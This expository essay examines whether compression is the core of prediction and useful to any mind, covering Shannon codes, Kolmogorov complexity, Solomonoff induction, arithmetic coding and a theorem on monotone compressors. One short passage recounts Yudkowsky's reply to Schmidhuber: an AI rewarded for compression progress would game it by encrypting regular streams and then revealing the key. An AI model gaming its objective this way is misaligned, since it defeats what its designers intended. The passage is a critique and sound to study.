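# Compression, prediction and intelligence: is compression useful to every mind?

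## The claim and the ideas it uses

Data compression means re-encoding data in fewer bits. Engineers use it to save storage space and transmission time. Compression is lossless if the receiver can recover the original exactly, and lossy if the encoder discards some of it. Since the middle of the twentieth century, mathematicians have also connected compression with prediction, because shortening a record requires finding regularities in it, and anyone predicting the future relies on past regularities. Many writers, most of them in computer science and artificial intelligence, go further and claim that compression is the abstract core of prediction, and is therefore useful to any intelligent being, whatever its goals.

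Put like that, the claim runs together at least four theses, and evidence for one need not be evidence for the others:

1. Every good predictor yields a good compressor.
2. A compressor is not yet a predictor.
3. Compression helps with almost any goal.
4. Compression is what gets selected, whether by reason, by training or by nature.

Mathematicians can prove or refute the step from predictors to compressors. Whether compression helps an animal find food depends on the animal and its environment, and only observation can show what natural selection or the training of an AI system rewards. The thesis that a compressor is not yet a predictor limits the popular claim, while the other theses support it. Some enthusiasts would deny this thesis.

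### Bits, codes and probabilities

A bit is the amount of information that a switch with two positions can store. N such switches can be set in 2^N ways, so they store N bits (Shannon, 1948, *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*). Five bits are enough to give each of the 26 Latin letters its own label, because 2^5 is 32 (Shen, 2014, *Algorithmic information theory*). Four bits give only 16 labels, which is too few.

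A code assigns a string of bits to each possible message. In Shannon's example, a source emits A half the time, B a quarter of the time, and C and D an eighth of the time each. The obvious code uses two bits for every letter. Shannon's code uses one bit for A (0), two for B (10) and three each for C (110) and D (111). No codeword is the beginning of another, so the receiver always knows where a letter ends. ABACABAD, which has the letters in their typical proportions, becomes 01001100100111. That is 14 bits, an average of 7/4 per letter, where the obvious code uses 16. The saving depends on these proportions, and the same code would use 24 bits for DDDDDDDD.

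A code therefore implies a prediction about which messages will come. A code that uses one bit for A, two for B and three for C suits probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. In general, a message of probability p ideally gets −log₂ p bits. Conversely, giving a message a codeword of L bits amounts to assuming that its probability is 2^−L. The ideal length is often not a whole number of bits, and arithmetic coding gets around this by encoding a long run of symbols together.

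In this literature, a predictor is a rule that gives probabilities for the next symbol, given the symbols so far. Its log loss is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. If a forecaster announces an 80% chance of rain on each of five days and it rains on four of them, her log loss is 0.32 bits for each wet day and 2.32 bits for the dry day, or 3.61 bits in total. The total would be 5 bits for a forecaster who always announces 50%, and 6.70 bits for one who always announces 99%, nearly all of it from the dry day. Log loss summed over a sequence is an ideal code length, so a code based on the first forecaster's probabilities would need 3.61 bits, rounding aside, to record the weather on those five days. This is most of the reason for believing that good predictors yield good compressors.

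Entropy is the lowest average code length a lossless code can reach for a given source. If successive symbols are independent, it equals −Σ p log₂ p bits per symbol, summed over the possible symbols. The four-letter source has an entropy of 7/4 bits per letter, so no lossless code for it can have a shorter average length than Shannon's. In a town where it rains on four days in five, independently from day to day, the entropy is 0.72 bits a day, which is the good forecaster's total divided by five.

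Letter frequencies are only one kind of pattern that reduces the number of bits needed to encode a text. Alkjash, in *Prediction = Compression [Transcript]*, a short 2020 talk to members of LessWrong, a forum on rationality and AI, described a language of three letters in which no letter comes twice in a row. If the letters are placed at the corners of a triangle, each letter after the first is one step clockwise or anticlockwise from the letter before, so a single bit is enough to record it. Without that restriction, three equally likely letters would need 1.58 bits each. Shannon had already used human guessing to measure the patterns of English. He reasoned that if a person can restore a text after half its letters have been deleted, more than half of the text is redundant. This and two other methods gave him a redundancy of roughly 50%, counting structure over stretches of up to about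 eight letters.

Entropy is a property of a source with probabilities, but some data have no obvious source. Kolmogorov (1968), in *Three Approaches to the Quantitative Definition of Information*, the English version of a 1965 Russian paper, asked how much information *War and Peace* contains, and whether it is reasonable to place the book in a set of "possible novels" and assign probabilities to them. He proposed measuring the information in the individual object instead. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that outputs it on a chosen universal computer, the reference machine. A million zeros have low complexity because a one-line program prints them. A million coin tosses almost certainly have a complexity close to a million bits, because there are far fewer short programs than long strings. Fewer than one string in a thousand has a program more than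 ten bits shorter than itself.

A string's complexity depends on the choice of reference machine, but changing the machine changes the complexity by at most a constant that is the same for all strings. Kolmogorov expected reasonable choices to differ by hundreds of bits, not tens of thousands. A difference of hundreds of bits hardly matters for a novel, but it makes the measure meaningless for a string of four digits. It is also impossible to compute the complexity of every string, because no method can determine, for every program, whether it will ever produce a result.

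### From telegraphy to a slogan

Shannon wanted to send messages efficiently and treated their meaning as irrelevant to the engineering problem. Ray Solomonoff, who had attended the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's courses at Chicago, took the step to induction, reasoning from what one has observed to what one has not. *Raymond J. Solomonoff 1926-2009* (Gács and Vitányi, 2011) dates his first report on the subject to November 1960. *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I* (Solomonoff, 1964) treats induction as extrapolating one very long sequence of symbols, and in one of its models the prior probability of a sequence depends on the lengths of the programs that output it. This grew into what others now call Solomonoff induction, prediction by a weighted mixture of all programs that fit the data. Kolmogorov independently reached the same measure of complexity while working on problems about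 information and randomness, and Gregory Chaitin was the third to invent it. In 1978 Jorma Rissanen turned the idea into a statistical rule, minimum description length (MDL), which he traced to Solomonoff's work.

Later writers made larger claims. In *On the intelligibility of the universe and the notions of simplicity*, Chaitin (2002) defended the thesis that "comprehension is compression". On this view, to comprehend is to explain many facts with few assumptions, and a theory is a program for calculating observations. In *Msg Len*, a six-line poem on LessWrong, Zack_M_Davis (2020) wrote that intelligence is prediction and prediction is compression. The poem's reasons are that compression means finding a code that shortens the data, codeword lengths are probabilities, codes are therefore probability distributions, and probability distributions are prediction strategies. These reasons all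 concern the link between compression and prediction, and the poem gives no argument that intelligence is prediction.

The best-known recent statement comes from Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, in a 2023 talk at the Simons Institute in Berkeley titled "An Observation on Generalization". A machine transcript appears on LessWrong as *On Ilya Sutskever's "A Theory of Unsupervised Learning"*. Sutskever wanted to explain why a system that trains on unlabelled data X should get better at some other task Y. He imagined joining the X and Y files end to end and giving the result to a very good compressor. The compressor will use patterns in X to shorten Y, and the saving over compressing the files separately measures the structure they share. He also called it well known that "there is a one-to-one correspondence between all compressors and all predictors". The Decoder's *OpenAI co-founder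 explains the secret sauce behind unsupervised learning* reported more cautiously that good compressors *can become* good predictors. Sutskever conceded that one can explain what GPT models do without mentioning compression, by supposing that they learn which text tends to follow which.

Tim Tyler, who often debated in LessWrong comments, argued that compressing a stream of data is largely what an agent needs to predict the future and build economical models. When an opponent took him to mean that compression solves the problem of intelligence, he denied it. He thought that many agents want to predict and model, but that these abilities are not the complete solution.

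### What comes after 0101

A very small case makes Sutskever's one-to-one correspondence look less secure. The program "print 01 fifty times" compresses the 100-symbol record 0101...01 well. So does "print 01 for ever", provided somebody adds where to stop reading. Both programs are short and fit every symbol of the record, but the first then halts and predicts nothing, while the second prints 0 as the 101st symbol. That prediction is correct only if the pattern continues, which the record doesn't guarantee. "Print 01 fifty times, then print 1 for ever" is only a little longer and also fits all 100 symbols, but it prints 1 next.

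Anyone who compresses a finite file without loss has to record where the file ends, which here takes the six bits that write the number 50 in binary. A predictor doesn't need the length, but it does need a rule that continues past the end. Gács and Vitányi describe the formal counterpart of this difference. Theorists define both the shortest program that outputs a string x and the shortest program that outputs some continuation of x. The length of the second program corresponds closely to Solomonoff's probabilities for prediction.

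They also describe how the difference came up at the 1956 Dartmouth meeting, which gave artificial intelligence its name. John McCarthy, one of the organisers, thought every mathematical problem could be put in the form "given a machine and a desired output, find an input that produces it". Solomonoff answered that predicting how a sequence continues does not fit that form. McCarthy then wondered whether, if we saw a machine produce the initial segment and carry on past it, we wouldn't accept the continuation as a reasonable extrapolation. The discussion ended there. But many machines produce the same initial segment and then continue it differently. Trusting one of them requires a further assumption, for instance that shorter programs are more likely to be right. The fact that a program compresses the record does not alone provide that assumption.

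A defender of the correspondence can fairly object that "print 01 fifty times" encodes a single file, whereas a real compressor is a scheme for all files. Such a scheme has one codeword for the record followed by 0 and another for the record followed by 1, and their lengths amount to probabilities. How far this objection reaches is a question for proofs. Even so, a compressor can exploit a regularity that is useless for forecasting in practice. One listener to Alkjash imagined an environment that shows a hash of an observation before the observation itself. A hash is a short fingerprint that is easy to compute from the data but very hard to reverse. Someone who stores both can save space by deleting the hash and recomputing it later, but a predictor who has seen only the hash still cannot tell what is coming. Another commenter answered that one could hash one's own guesses, starting with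 the most plausible, until one matches or time runs out. That seems right, and it means the difference is computing time, because the compressor can recompute the hash quickly while the predictor may have to search for longer than anyone can wait.

Abram Demski, another speaker at the same event, objected that only *sequential* prediction equals compression. A reasoner also holds beliefs about a broad range of things without knowing which of them it will observe, or when, and wants all of those beliefs to be good. Alkjash suspected that some compression rate would correspond to this case as well, but had not worked it out. For now, "prediction" in the slogan covers guessing the next symbol, but not everything that people call foresight.

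### What usefulness for almost any goal would take

A thing is universally instrumental if it helps achieve almost any goal in almost any environment. A list of cases where it helped would not show that compression is universally instrumental.

"Almost any" assumes some way of weighing goals and environments, since exceptions are easy to find. In a world of fair coin tosses, there is nothing to compress, and Sutskever acknowledges that learning from unlabelled data fails if the data come from a uniform distribution. If one fixed action achieves a goal, an agent doesn't need to predict anything to achieve it.

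Kolmogorov acknowledged that his concept of complexity has an important disadvantage: it ignores how hard a program is to prepare or run. Some objects can be restored by a very short program, but only after computations of "a thoroughly unreal duration". An agent with a deadline may do better with a large table of answers that it can look up at once.

For compression to be useful, the bits it saves must also matter to the goal, but code length counts all bits equally. A commenter on Alkjash's talk imagined a few bits about something momentous mixed in with a vast quantity of cat videos. Anyone trying to compress all of it would spend most of their effort on the mechanics of cat fur and the statistics of camera noise, because those account for most of the bits. The commenter granted that perfect compression would predict everything as well as possible. But imperfect compression, the only kind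 anyone has, can look almost perfect while missing the one thing that matters.

The hardest requirement is that the benefit must come from compression itself. An agent that predicts well could build a good compressor but may never compress anything. If its success comes from its predictions alone, then almost any goal calls for prediction, and the ability to compress is a by-product. Advocates need to show either that agents come to predict well by looking for short descriptions, or that short descriptions are useful in themselves because memory is scarce or channels are narrow.

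Making compression an AI's final goal is a different proposal, with its own problems. Another comment on the talk describes an exchange from 2009. Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist, proposed that an AI should aim to compress its sensory data better over time, and expected it to do science and make art. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, replied that it would instead build devices that encrypt highly regular streams of ones and zeros and then reveal the key.

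### Selected by what?

The thesis that compression is selected for is ambiguous, because "selection criterion" can mean a rule for choosing hypotheses, a score for ranking systems, or a trait that survival or training rewards.

A rule for choosing hypotheses is advice to a reasoner. The MDL rule is to choose the hypothesis that minimises the total bits needed to state the hypothesis and then the data given the hypothesis. For the 0101 record, "these are coin tosses" takes few bits to state but leaves 100 bits of data to write out. "01 repeats" takes perhaps a few more bits to state but, once the length is fixed, leaves no data to write out, so the rule favours it. A score measures a system's performance. To compare two systems, one gives them the same text, adds up the log loss of each, and ranks them by the totals. A rewarded trait causes organisms to leave more descendants, or causes a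 training procedure to keep one setting of a network over another.

Evidence for one of these senses is weak evidence for the others. The advice to compress could be excellent even if no brain has ever followed it. A compression score could rank systems by ability very well even if compression isn't what makes them capable. Training comes closest to joining the senses, since developers train language models to lower their log loss on text, which is the ideal code length of that text. But ordinary log loss leaves out the bits needed to write down the network's parameters, which Sutskever noted a full account of compression must include. Such training therefore directly rewards shortening one part of the description length, and whether it also keeps the other part small is a separate question.

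## Proofs that turn predictors into compressors and back

Sutskever's one-to-one correspondence between compressors and predictors has two directions. A coding method from the 1970s turns any predictor into a compressor. Turning a compressor into a predictor is easy to describe, but the obvious calculation has too many terms for any real computer to finish. In October 2026 three computer scientists proved that a fast calculation exists for one class of compressors. They also proved that no fast calculation works for all compressors, given a widely held assumption in cryptography.

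### Arithmetic coding

Arithmetic coding, which Richard Pasco and Jorma Rissanen published in the 1970s, represents a message as an interval of numbers between 0 and 1. The encoder starts with the full interval and divides it among the possible first symbols, giving each a share equal to its predicted probability. It keeps the share of the symbol that came first, divides that share among the possible second symbols in the same way, and continues to the end of the message.

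If a predictor always gives probability 3/4 to the letter a and 1/4 to b, an encoder can represent the message aab by repeatedly narrowing the interval from 0 to 1. At each step, a gets the lower three quarters of the current interval and b gets the top quarter. The first a leaves 0 to 0.75, the second leaves 0 to 0.5625, and the b leaves 0.421875 to 0.5625. The width of this final interval is 3/4 × 3/4 × 1/4, or 9/64, which is the probability the predictor gave to the whole message. The ideal code length for a message of that probability is −log₂(9/64), or about 2.83 bits.

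The encoder now needs a string of bits such that every number whose binary expansion starts with that string lies inside the interval. The string 0111 works, since it covers the numbers from 0.4375 to 0.5. No three-bit string works, because 011 covers 0.375 to 0.5 and 100 covers 0.5 to 0.625, and each extends past one end of the interval. So the codeword has four bits. The single bit 1 wouldn't be enough, even though 0.1 in binary is one half, which lies in the interval. The codewords of other messages also start with 1, so the receiver couldn't tell where this one ended.

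The receiver runs the same predictor and repeats the divisions. The binary number 0.0111 is 0.4375 in decimal. This is below 0.75, so the first letter is a. It is also below 0.5625, so the second letter is a. It is above 0.421875, so the third letter is b. If both sides know that the message has three letters, the receiver stops there; otherwise the alphabet needs an extra symbol to mark the end.

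For a message of probability p, the encoder never needs more than −log₂ p bits, rounded up to a whole number, plus one. A string of that length covers at most half the width of the message's interval, so the string that covers the midpoint lies entirely inside it. Rounding up adds less than one bit, so the total overhead is less than two bits per message, however long the message is. A code that gave each letter its own codeword would use at least one bit for every a, although an a of probability 3/4 carries only 0.42 bits of information. For a thousand letters from a source that produces a three times in four, such a code uses at least 1,000 bits, while arithmetic coding averages less than 814. Peter Grünwald's *A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle* makes the general point that rounding letter by letter adds an overhead that grows with the length of the message,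 so one should design the code for the whole sequence at once.

These figures hold for exact arithmetic. According to *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023), rounding errors add a negligible amount when a computer uses 32-bit or 64-bit numbers. The probabilities may also change from one step to the next. They can come from a table of letter frequencies or from a language model that revises its forecast after every word, as long as the source never gives probability zero to something that then happens.

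### What bad predictions cost

The cost of a bad prediction follows from the length of the codewords. Write M(x) for the probability that the predictor gives to a complete message x, and D(x) for the probability with which the source really produces it. The codeword for x has at most −log₂ M(x) + 2 bits. Averaging over the messages that the source produces gives

average code length ≤ Σ D(x) log₂(1/M(x)) + 2.

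The sum is the predictor's expected log loss, also known as the cross-entropy. It splits into two parts:

Σ D(x) log₂(1/M(x)) = Σ D(x) log₂(1/D(x)) + Σ D(x) log₂(D(x)/M(x)).

The first term on the right is the entropy of the source, which no predictor can change. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is how much the predictor's loss exceeds the lowest possible loss. It is never negative, and it is zero only if the predictor gives the true probabilities. So the average code length is at most the entropy plus the KL divergence plus 2 bits.

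In a town where it rains on four days in five, a thousand days of weather have an entropy of 722 bits. A code based on a forecaster who always announces an 80% chance of rain needs at most 724 bits on average. If the forecaster always announces 50%, the code needs about 1,000 bits, 278 more than the entropy. If she always announces 99%, it needs about 1,340, which is 618 more than the entropy and worse than writing one bit per day with no forecaster. Yet if the forecasters only had to name the more likely outcome, those who announce 80% and 99% would both say "rain" every day and be right equally often. It is a theorem that every predictor with low log loss yields a good compressor, but a predictor that is good only at picking the most likely outcome may not.

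The formula, like ordinary log loss, leaves out the bits needed to describe the predictor itself. *Compression via Pre-trained Transformers* (Heurtel-Depeiges, Ruoss and colleagues, 2025) explains why those bits count. If Alice compresses data with a neural network, Bob cannot decode the result unless she also sends the network's weights or a recipe for training the same network. For a large language model and a modest file, the weights take far more space than the compression saves.

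### From code lengths to probabilities

Now suppose that somebody supplies a compressor and no predictor. Its code lengths already behave like probabilities, because of a result known as Kraft's inequality. If no codeword is the beginning of another, and the codewords have lengths L₁, L₂ and so on, then

2^−L₁ + 2^−L₂ + … ≤ 1.

To see why, give each codeword the interval of numbers between 0 and 1 whose binary expansion starts with it. A codeword of L bits gets an interval of width 2^−L. The intervals are disjoint because no codeword is the beginning of another, so their widths add up to at most 1. Conversely, given any lengths that satisfy the inequality, one can cut off intervals of the right widths one after another, widest first, and read a codeword from each.

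Cutting in order of width may put the messages out of alphabetical order. *Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness* (2021) gives a construction that keeps the order. Its intervals may not line up with binary intervals, but each contains a binary interval at least a quarter as wide, so a codeword grows by at most two bits.

One can therefore treat 2^−L(x) as the probability that the compressor assigns to x. If these probabilities sum to less than 1, the rest is unassigned. For example, the five-bit labels for the 26 letters use up 26/32, and the remaining 6/32 belongs to the six unused labels. *Large-scale network motif analysis using compression* (2017) illustrates these probabilities with a decompressor that reads coin tosses until it produces an output. A message whose codeword has L bits comes out with probability 2^−L, because the first L tosses must match the codeword.

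The log loss of these probabilities on a message x is exactly L(x), the length of its codeword. The probabilities are for complete messages, but they can be added up to predict the next symbol. After the letters aa, the probability of b is the total probability of all messages that start with aab, divided by the total for all messages that start with aa. Any compressor can be turned into a predictor this way, and the predictor's total log loss on a message is no greater than the message's compressed length.

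This confirms the reply to the "print 01 fifty times" objection, that a compressor for all files does imply a forecast. But the forecast goes no further than the longest allowed file, so a compressor that handles only files of exactly 100 symbols implies nothing about symbol 101.

The sum is hard to compute because it has a term for every possible continuation. If messages are 1,000 bits long and 100 bits are already known, there are 2^900 terms. Solomonoff induction assumes unlimited computing, so the number of terms doesn't matter there, but a real computer needs a shortcut.

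### Appending one symbol at a time

As a shortcut, Delétang and his co-authors compress the text so far, compress it again with each possible next symbol appended, and compare the lengths. Each extra bit halves a symbol's weight, so the weight of symbol s is 2 to the power of (the compressed length without s minus the compressed length with s). Suppose a and b are the only possible symbols, and the text so far compresses to 812 bits. If the length stays at 812 with a appended and grows to 813 with b appended, then a has twice the weight of b. Scaling the weights to add up to 1 gives probabilities of 2/3 for a and 1/3 for b.

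Delétang and colleagues used gzip, a common general-purpose compressor, to fill in photographs 500 pixels wide. They supplied the left half of each row and generated the right half one pixel at a time, treating each row separately. They did the same with Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters. They judged some of Chinchilla's continuations visually appropriate at first, though these got worse as errors accumulated. Gzip's continuations were much noisier. The researchers acknowledge that there is no strong guarantee that a good compression rate leads to good samples.

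If a text uses only the letters a and b, the probability that it starts with aa must equal the sum of the probabilities that it starts with aaa and with aab. The weights implied by gzip's lengths for partial files need not obey this rule. If a compressed file stays at 812 bits whichever letter is appended, each letter gets a weight of 1, as though both were certain. Scaling the weights to sum to 1 then gives each letter an uninformative probability of 1/2.

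Ratsaby (2010), in *Prediction by Compression*, had already run into such ties. He generated random binary sequences in which even the best predictor would be wrong about 30% of the time. He then predicted what came next by choosing the candidate that compressed better together with the recent past, and the error rate was well above 30%. To add redundancy, he recoded the sequence as transitions between short blocks of bits and wrote each transition several times, but the error rate stayed around 40%. The two candidates usually compressed to the same length, so the prediction was a random guess. To make any difference in length visible, he repeated each candidate 2,000 times as well. The error rate then fell towards 30%, at least when the blocks were long enough to cover the earlier bits that the next bit depended on. With four-bit blocks and a source in which each bit depended on the previous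 five, the predictions were barely better than guessing.

Ratsaby concluded that prediction by compression works, but the results depended heavily on the compressor. His good results came from PPM (prediction by partial matching), which estimates the probability of each next symbol and passes it to an arithmetic coder, so his procedure largely recovered a predictor already inside the compressor. With LZMA, which relies mainly on a dictionary of earlier strings, the error rate remained above 40% even on a source that PPM had handled well.

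Gzip also uses a dictionary, so it can encode a string that has occurred before as a reference to the earlier occurrence. Appending the whole string therefore adds little to the compressed size. But a method that tries one byte at a time never tests the whole string, so it misses the continuation that gzip compresses best.

This shortcut would make even an excellent compressor's forecasts less accurate, because code lengths are whole numbers. *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression* (Mazor, Morgan and Pass, 2026) gives the example of a source that produces 0 with probability 0.6 and 1 with probability 0.4. The ratio of the two forecast probabilities must be a power of two, so the available forecasts are 1/2 and 1/2, 2/3 and 1/3, 4/5 and 1/5, and so on. The closest, 2/3 and 1/3, has an excess loss of 0.014 bits per symbol, or at least 14,000 bits over a million symbols. A forecast based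 on the code lengths of complete messages loses bits to rounding only once. Still, 0.014 bits is small beside the source's entropy of 0.97 bits per symbol, so rounding alone can hardly explain why gzip's photographs looked so noisy. The dictionary probably matters more.

### Compressors that keep alphabetical order

Mazor and colleagues asked when a compressor can be turned into a good predictor that a real computer can run. Their answer is about monotone compressors, whose codewords keep the alphabetical order of the inputs. Shannon's code for four letters is monotone because the codewords for A, B, C and D (0, 10, 110 and 111) are in the same order as the letters. If D were the most common letter and had the codeword 0 while A had 111, the code could compress just as well, but it wouldn't be monotone.

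They call an algorithm efficient if its running time grows no faster than some polynomial in the length of the message. A predictor is δ-optimal if its expected log loss on complete messages is at most δ bits above the entropy of the source, and a compressor is δ-optimal if its average code length is. The theorem then has two halves:

- From an efficient δ-optimal predictor, one can construct an efficient monotone compressor that is (δ + 2)-optimal.
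- From an efficient δ-optimal monotone compressor, one can construct an efficient δ-optimal predictor.

Arithmetic coding proves the first half. It is monotone because it lays out the intervals in alphabetical order. It is efficient because the encoder can find a message's interval without listing all the messages that come before it. Each earlier message matches the given one up to some position and then has an earlier letter there, so the encoder only has to add up one probability for each position. The 2 bits are the overhead of arithmetic coding. No method, even one that ignores alphabetical order, can guarantee an overhead of less than one bit for every source.

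For the second half, Mazor and colleagues start by decoding random bits. They draw a random string at least as long as the longest codeword, read it from the left until they reach a codeword, and output the message it stands for. If the string doesn't start with a codeword, they output the last message whose codeword comes before the string in alphabetical order, or the first message if there is none. A message whose codeword has L bits comes out with probability at least 2^−L, so the log loss on it is at most L. The predictor therefore has the same δ as the compressor.

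Suppose that the messages are pairs of letters and the code is the one in this table:

| Message | Codeword | Three-bit strings that decode to it | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| aa | 0 | 000, 001, 010, 011 | 4/8 |
| ab | 10 | 100, 101 | 2/8 |
| ba | 110 | 110 | 1/8 |
| bb | 111 | 111 | 1/8 |

Six of the eight strings give a message that starts with *a*, so the predictor assigns a probability of 6/8 to *a* as the first letter. Four of those six continue with another *a*, so after a first *a* it assigns a probability of 4/6 to a second. For the source that produces *a* three times in four, this code averages 1.69 bits per pair, against an entropy of 1.62. The predictor's expected log loss is also 1.69.

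Counting the strings one by one is easy when there are eight, but impossible when each string has 1,000 bits. Fortunately, as the random string moves up in alphabetical order, the decoded message never moves back. All the strings that give messages with a certain beginning therefore form one unbroken block, and we need only find its two ends to count them. A binary search finds each end by repeated halving. For example, to find where messages starting with b begin in the table, we can first try string number 4, counting from 0, which is 100. It gives ab, so the boundary is higher. Number 6 gives ba, so the boundary is at 6 or lower. Number 5 gives ab, so the boundary is at 6. For strings of 1,000 bits, the search takes about 1,000 trials, while counting would take 2^1000.

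Decoding works the same way and doesn't require a decompressor. To decode a codeword, one compresses a message from the middle of the alphabetical list, checks whether the result comes before or after the codeword, discards the half of the list that can't contain the message, and repeats. People find a name in a printed telephone directory the same way, but if the names were in random order, they would have to read through them one by one.

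### A source that compresses well but defies prediction

Mazor and colleagues show that whether a cleverer construction could do without alphabetical order depends on whether one-way functions exist. A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to invert. Given its output for a random input, no efficient algorithm has more than a negligible chance of finding an input that produces it. Multiplying two large primes is a candidate, because nobody knows an efficient way to recover the primes from their product. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, and a proof would also settle a famous open problem in computer science by showing that P is not equal to NP. But cryptographers widely believe that they exist, and much of modern cryptography depends on them.

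If one-way functions exist, so do pseudorandom generators. A pseudorandom generator g stretches a short random string, the seed, into a longer string that no efficient test can distinguish from a truly random one. Mazor and colleagues use a generator that turns n bits into 2n. Their source draws a random seed x and outputs 3n bits, g(x) followed by x.

The seed determines the whole message, so the entropy is n bits. The compressor keeps only the last n bits, which are the seed, and the decompressor runs g on the seed to recover the rest. Both algorithms are fast. Every codeword is n bits long, so the code length equals the entropy.

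A predictor must predict g(x) before it receives the seed. An efficient predictor can do little better than assign probability 1/2 to each of the 2n bits in g(x), so it loses about 2n bits on them. Their entropy is at most n, so about n bits of the loss are excess, even before the predictor reaches the second part of the message. Mazor and colleagues prove that for any ε above zero, every efficient predictor has an excess loss of at least (1 − ε)n bits once n is large enough. If n = 1,000 is large enough, the compressor needs 1,000 bits for a message on which any efficient predictor loses nearly 2,000 bits or more.

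Their proof shows that a better predictor would break the generator. Suppose, with ε = 0.1, that some efficient predictor had an excess loss below 0.9n. On average it would then lose less than 1.9n bits on g(x). When n is large, this means that for nearly 5% of seeds or more, it would have to give g(x) at least 32 times 2^−2n, the probability of any one string of 2n coin tosses. The predictor could then be used as a test, which a string of 2n bits passes if the predictor gives it at least 32 times the coin-toss probability. The probabilities that the predictor gives to all such strings add up to 1, so at most one string in 32, or 3.1%, can pass. The test would therefore pass nearly 5% or more of generated strings but at most 3.1% of random ones. The definition of a pseudorandom generator rules out any efficient test that separates the two.

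The compressor for this source is very far from monotone, because alphabetical order sorts the messages by g(x) but the codewords by x, and g scrambles the order. No efficient monotone compressor could come close to this source's entropy, since the theorem would turn it into an efficient predictor for the source, which cannot exist.

It matters that the seed comes last, because a compressor can use the end of a file to explain the beginning, while a predictor must predict each part using only what came before it. If the source emitted x first and g(x) afterwards, an efficient predictor would lose n bits on the seed and then nothing, since it could compute g(x) from x. One of Alkjash's listeners imagined an environment with the same structure as the example, which shows a hash before the observation.

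In cryptography, a source's pseudoentropy measures how random it looks to an efficient observer, and its next-bit pseudoentropy measures how random it looks to one who guesses one bit at a time. Mazor and colleagues conclude from the theorem that next-bit pseudoentropy equals, to within 2 bits, the shortest length an efficient monotone compressor can achieve. The seeded source has n bits of entropy but almost 2n bits or more of next-bit pseudoentropy.

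### If there are no one-way functions

The converse uses a slightly weaker kind of function, the infinitely-often one-way function, which has to be hard to invert only for infinitely many input lengths rather than for all sufficiently large ones. If even these functions don't exist, alphabetical order no longer matters. One can construct an efficient predictor that comes very close to δ-optimal from any efficient δ-optimal compressor for a source that an efficient program can sample.

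Decoding random bits with an efficient decompressor still produces messages with suitable probabilities, even when the code is not monotone, and these probabilities define a δ-optimal predictor. Its forecasts are harder to compute, because the random strings that lead to a given beginning may now be scattered throughout the list, where a binary search cannot count them. Mazor and colleagues instead rely on a 1989 theorem by Russell Impagliazzo and Michael Luby. For any efficient way of producing messages from random bits, there is a function whose inversion lets one estimate the probability of the next bit. If no function is one-way, even infinitely often, then this function can be inverted.

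The result is weaker than the one for monotone compressors. The probability that the predictor gives any event differs from a δ-optimal predictor's by at most a small amount, chosen in advance. This does not bound the log loss in the same way, because a predictor can meet this condition while giving probability zero to a very rare message, and its loss is infinite if that message occurs.

### How much of the correspondence survives

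The second thesis, that a compressor is not yet a predictor, is right or wrong depending on how much computing one allows. With unlimited computing, compressors and predictors are interchangeable to within 2 bits per message, because one can add up the probabilities of all continuations. With realistic limits on computing, and on the standard assumption that one-way functions exist, some compressors have no equally good predictor, and the gap grows with the length of the message. Sutskever's correspondence "between all compressors and all predictors" is then false for efficient algorithms, unless it is restricted to monotone compressors.

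The negative result applies to animals and AI systems because their computing is limited. But it proves only that some source of this kind exists, and Mazor and colleagues designed theirs to defeat prediction. The proof doesn't show that weather, speech or photographs hide their seeds in this way. They suggest that the need for monotonicity explains why predictors made from compressors have done worse in practice than compressors made from language models. They grant that the difference in computing power between language models and ordinary compressors may also play a part. For gzip, the monotonicity explanation is plausible at most in part. Delétang and colleagues and Ratsaby never computed the probabilities of complete messages, and the ties, the rounding and the one-byte horizon would have hurt their predictions even if no one-way functions existed.

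## Proofs about ideal induction: all programs against the shortest one

The source that emits its seed last defeats only predictors with limited computing power. Solomonoff ignored that limit and asked how well anyone could predict a source if all they knew was that some program could imitate it. He proposed averaging over all programs, which has strong guarantees. The single shortest program is the best compression of a record in the most literal sense, but it often predicts less well than the average, contrary to what someone who thinks compression is the core of prediction would hope.

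### Why a mixture never falls far behind

The guarantees rest on a short argument that also works for the three weather forecasters who always announce the same chance of rain: 80%, 50% and 99% respectively. For a record of five days, four of them wet, the first forecaster's probability is 0.082, the second's is 0.031 and the third's is 0.010. A mixture that weights them equally gives the record their average probability, 0.041. Its log loss is 4.61 bits, one bit more than the best forecaster's 3.61.

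Each day, the mixture's forecast is a weighted average of the three forecasts. After each day, it multiplies each forecaster's weight by the probability she gave to what happened, then rescales the weights to add up to 1. After these five days, the weights are 67%, 25% and 8%, and the mixture's forecast for the sixth day is a 74% chance of rain.

Write μᵢ(x) for the probability that forecaster i gives to a record x, and wᵢ for her starting weight. The mixture gives x the probability

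ξ(x) = w₁μ₁(x) + w₂μ₂(x) + …

No term is negative, so ξ(x) is at least wᵢμᵢ(x) for every i. In the vocabulary of Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, the mixture dominates every member of the pool. Taking logarithms gives

−log₂ ξ(x) ≤ −log₂ μᵢ(x) + log₂(1/wᵢ).

The left side is the mixture's total log loss, and −log₂ μᵢ(x) is the loss of forecaster i. The mixture's regret, the difference between the two, is therefore at most log₂(1/wᵢ) bits. With three equal weights, that is 1.58 bits, however many days are forecast. The proof assumes nothing about the weather, so the bound holds even if an adversary who knows the mixture chooses the weather to make it predict badly.

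A coder could reach the same bound by using log₂(1/wᵢ) bits to name a forecaster and then encoding the data with her code. Coding with the mixture doesn't require naming a forecaster, so it usually saves some of those bits.

### All programs at once

Solomonoff's pool contains every program. Imagine that the reference machine reads an endless tape of coin tosses as its program, and let M(x) be the probability that its output starts with x. A program of L bits stands at the start of the tape with probability 2^−L, so

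M(x) = Σ 2^−L(p),

where the sum runs over the programs p whose output starts with x. (Each program counts once, without any bits that the machine doesn't need to read.) The forecast that 1 comes after x is M(x1)/M(x).

This mixture dominates every computable predictor, meaning one whose probabilities a program can calculate. Let K be the length of the shortest such program, and μ(x) the probability that the predictor gives to x. The probability that the tape starts with this program is 2^−K. When it does, the machine can use the program to decode the rest of the tape, as a decompressor turns random bits into messages, and the output then starts with x with probability μ(x). So M(x) ≥ 2^−K μ(x), apart from a constant factor that depends on the reference machine. The regret against this predictor is at most about K bits on any sequence. For example, if a weather model can be written in a million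 bits, the mixture's regret against it is at most about a million bits, however long the weather record is.

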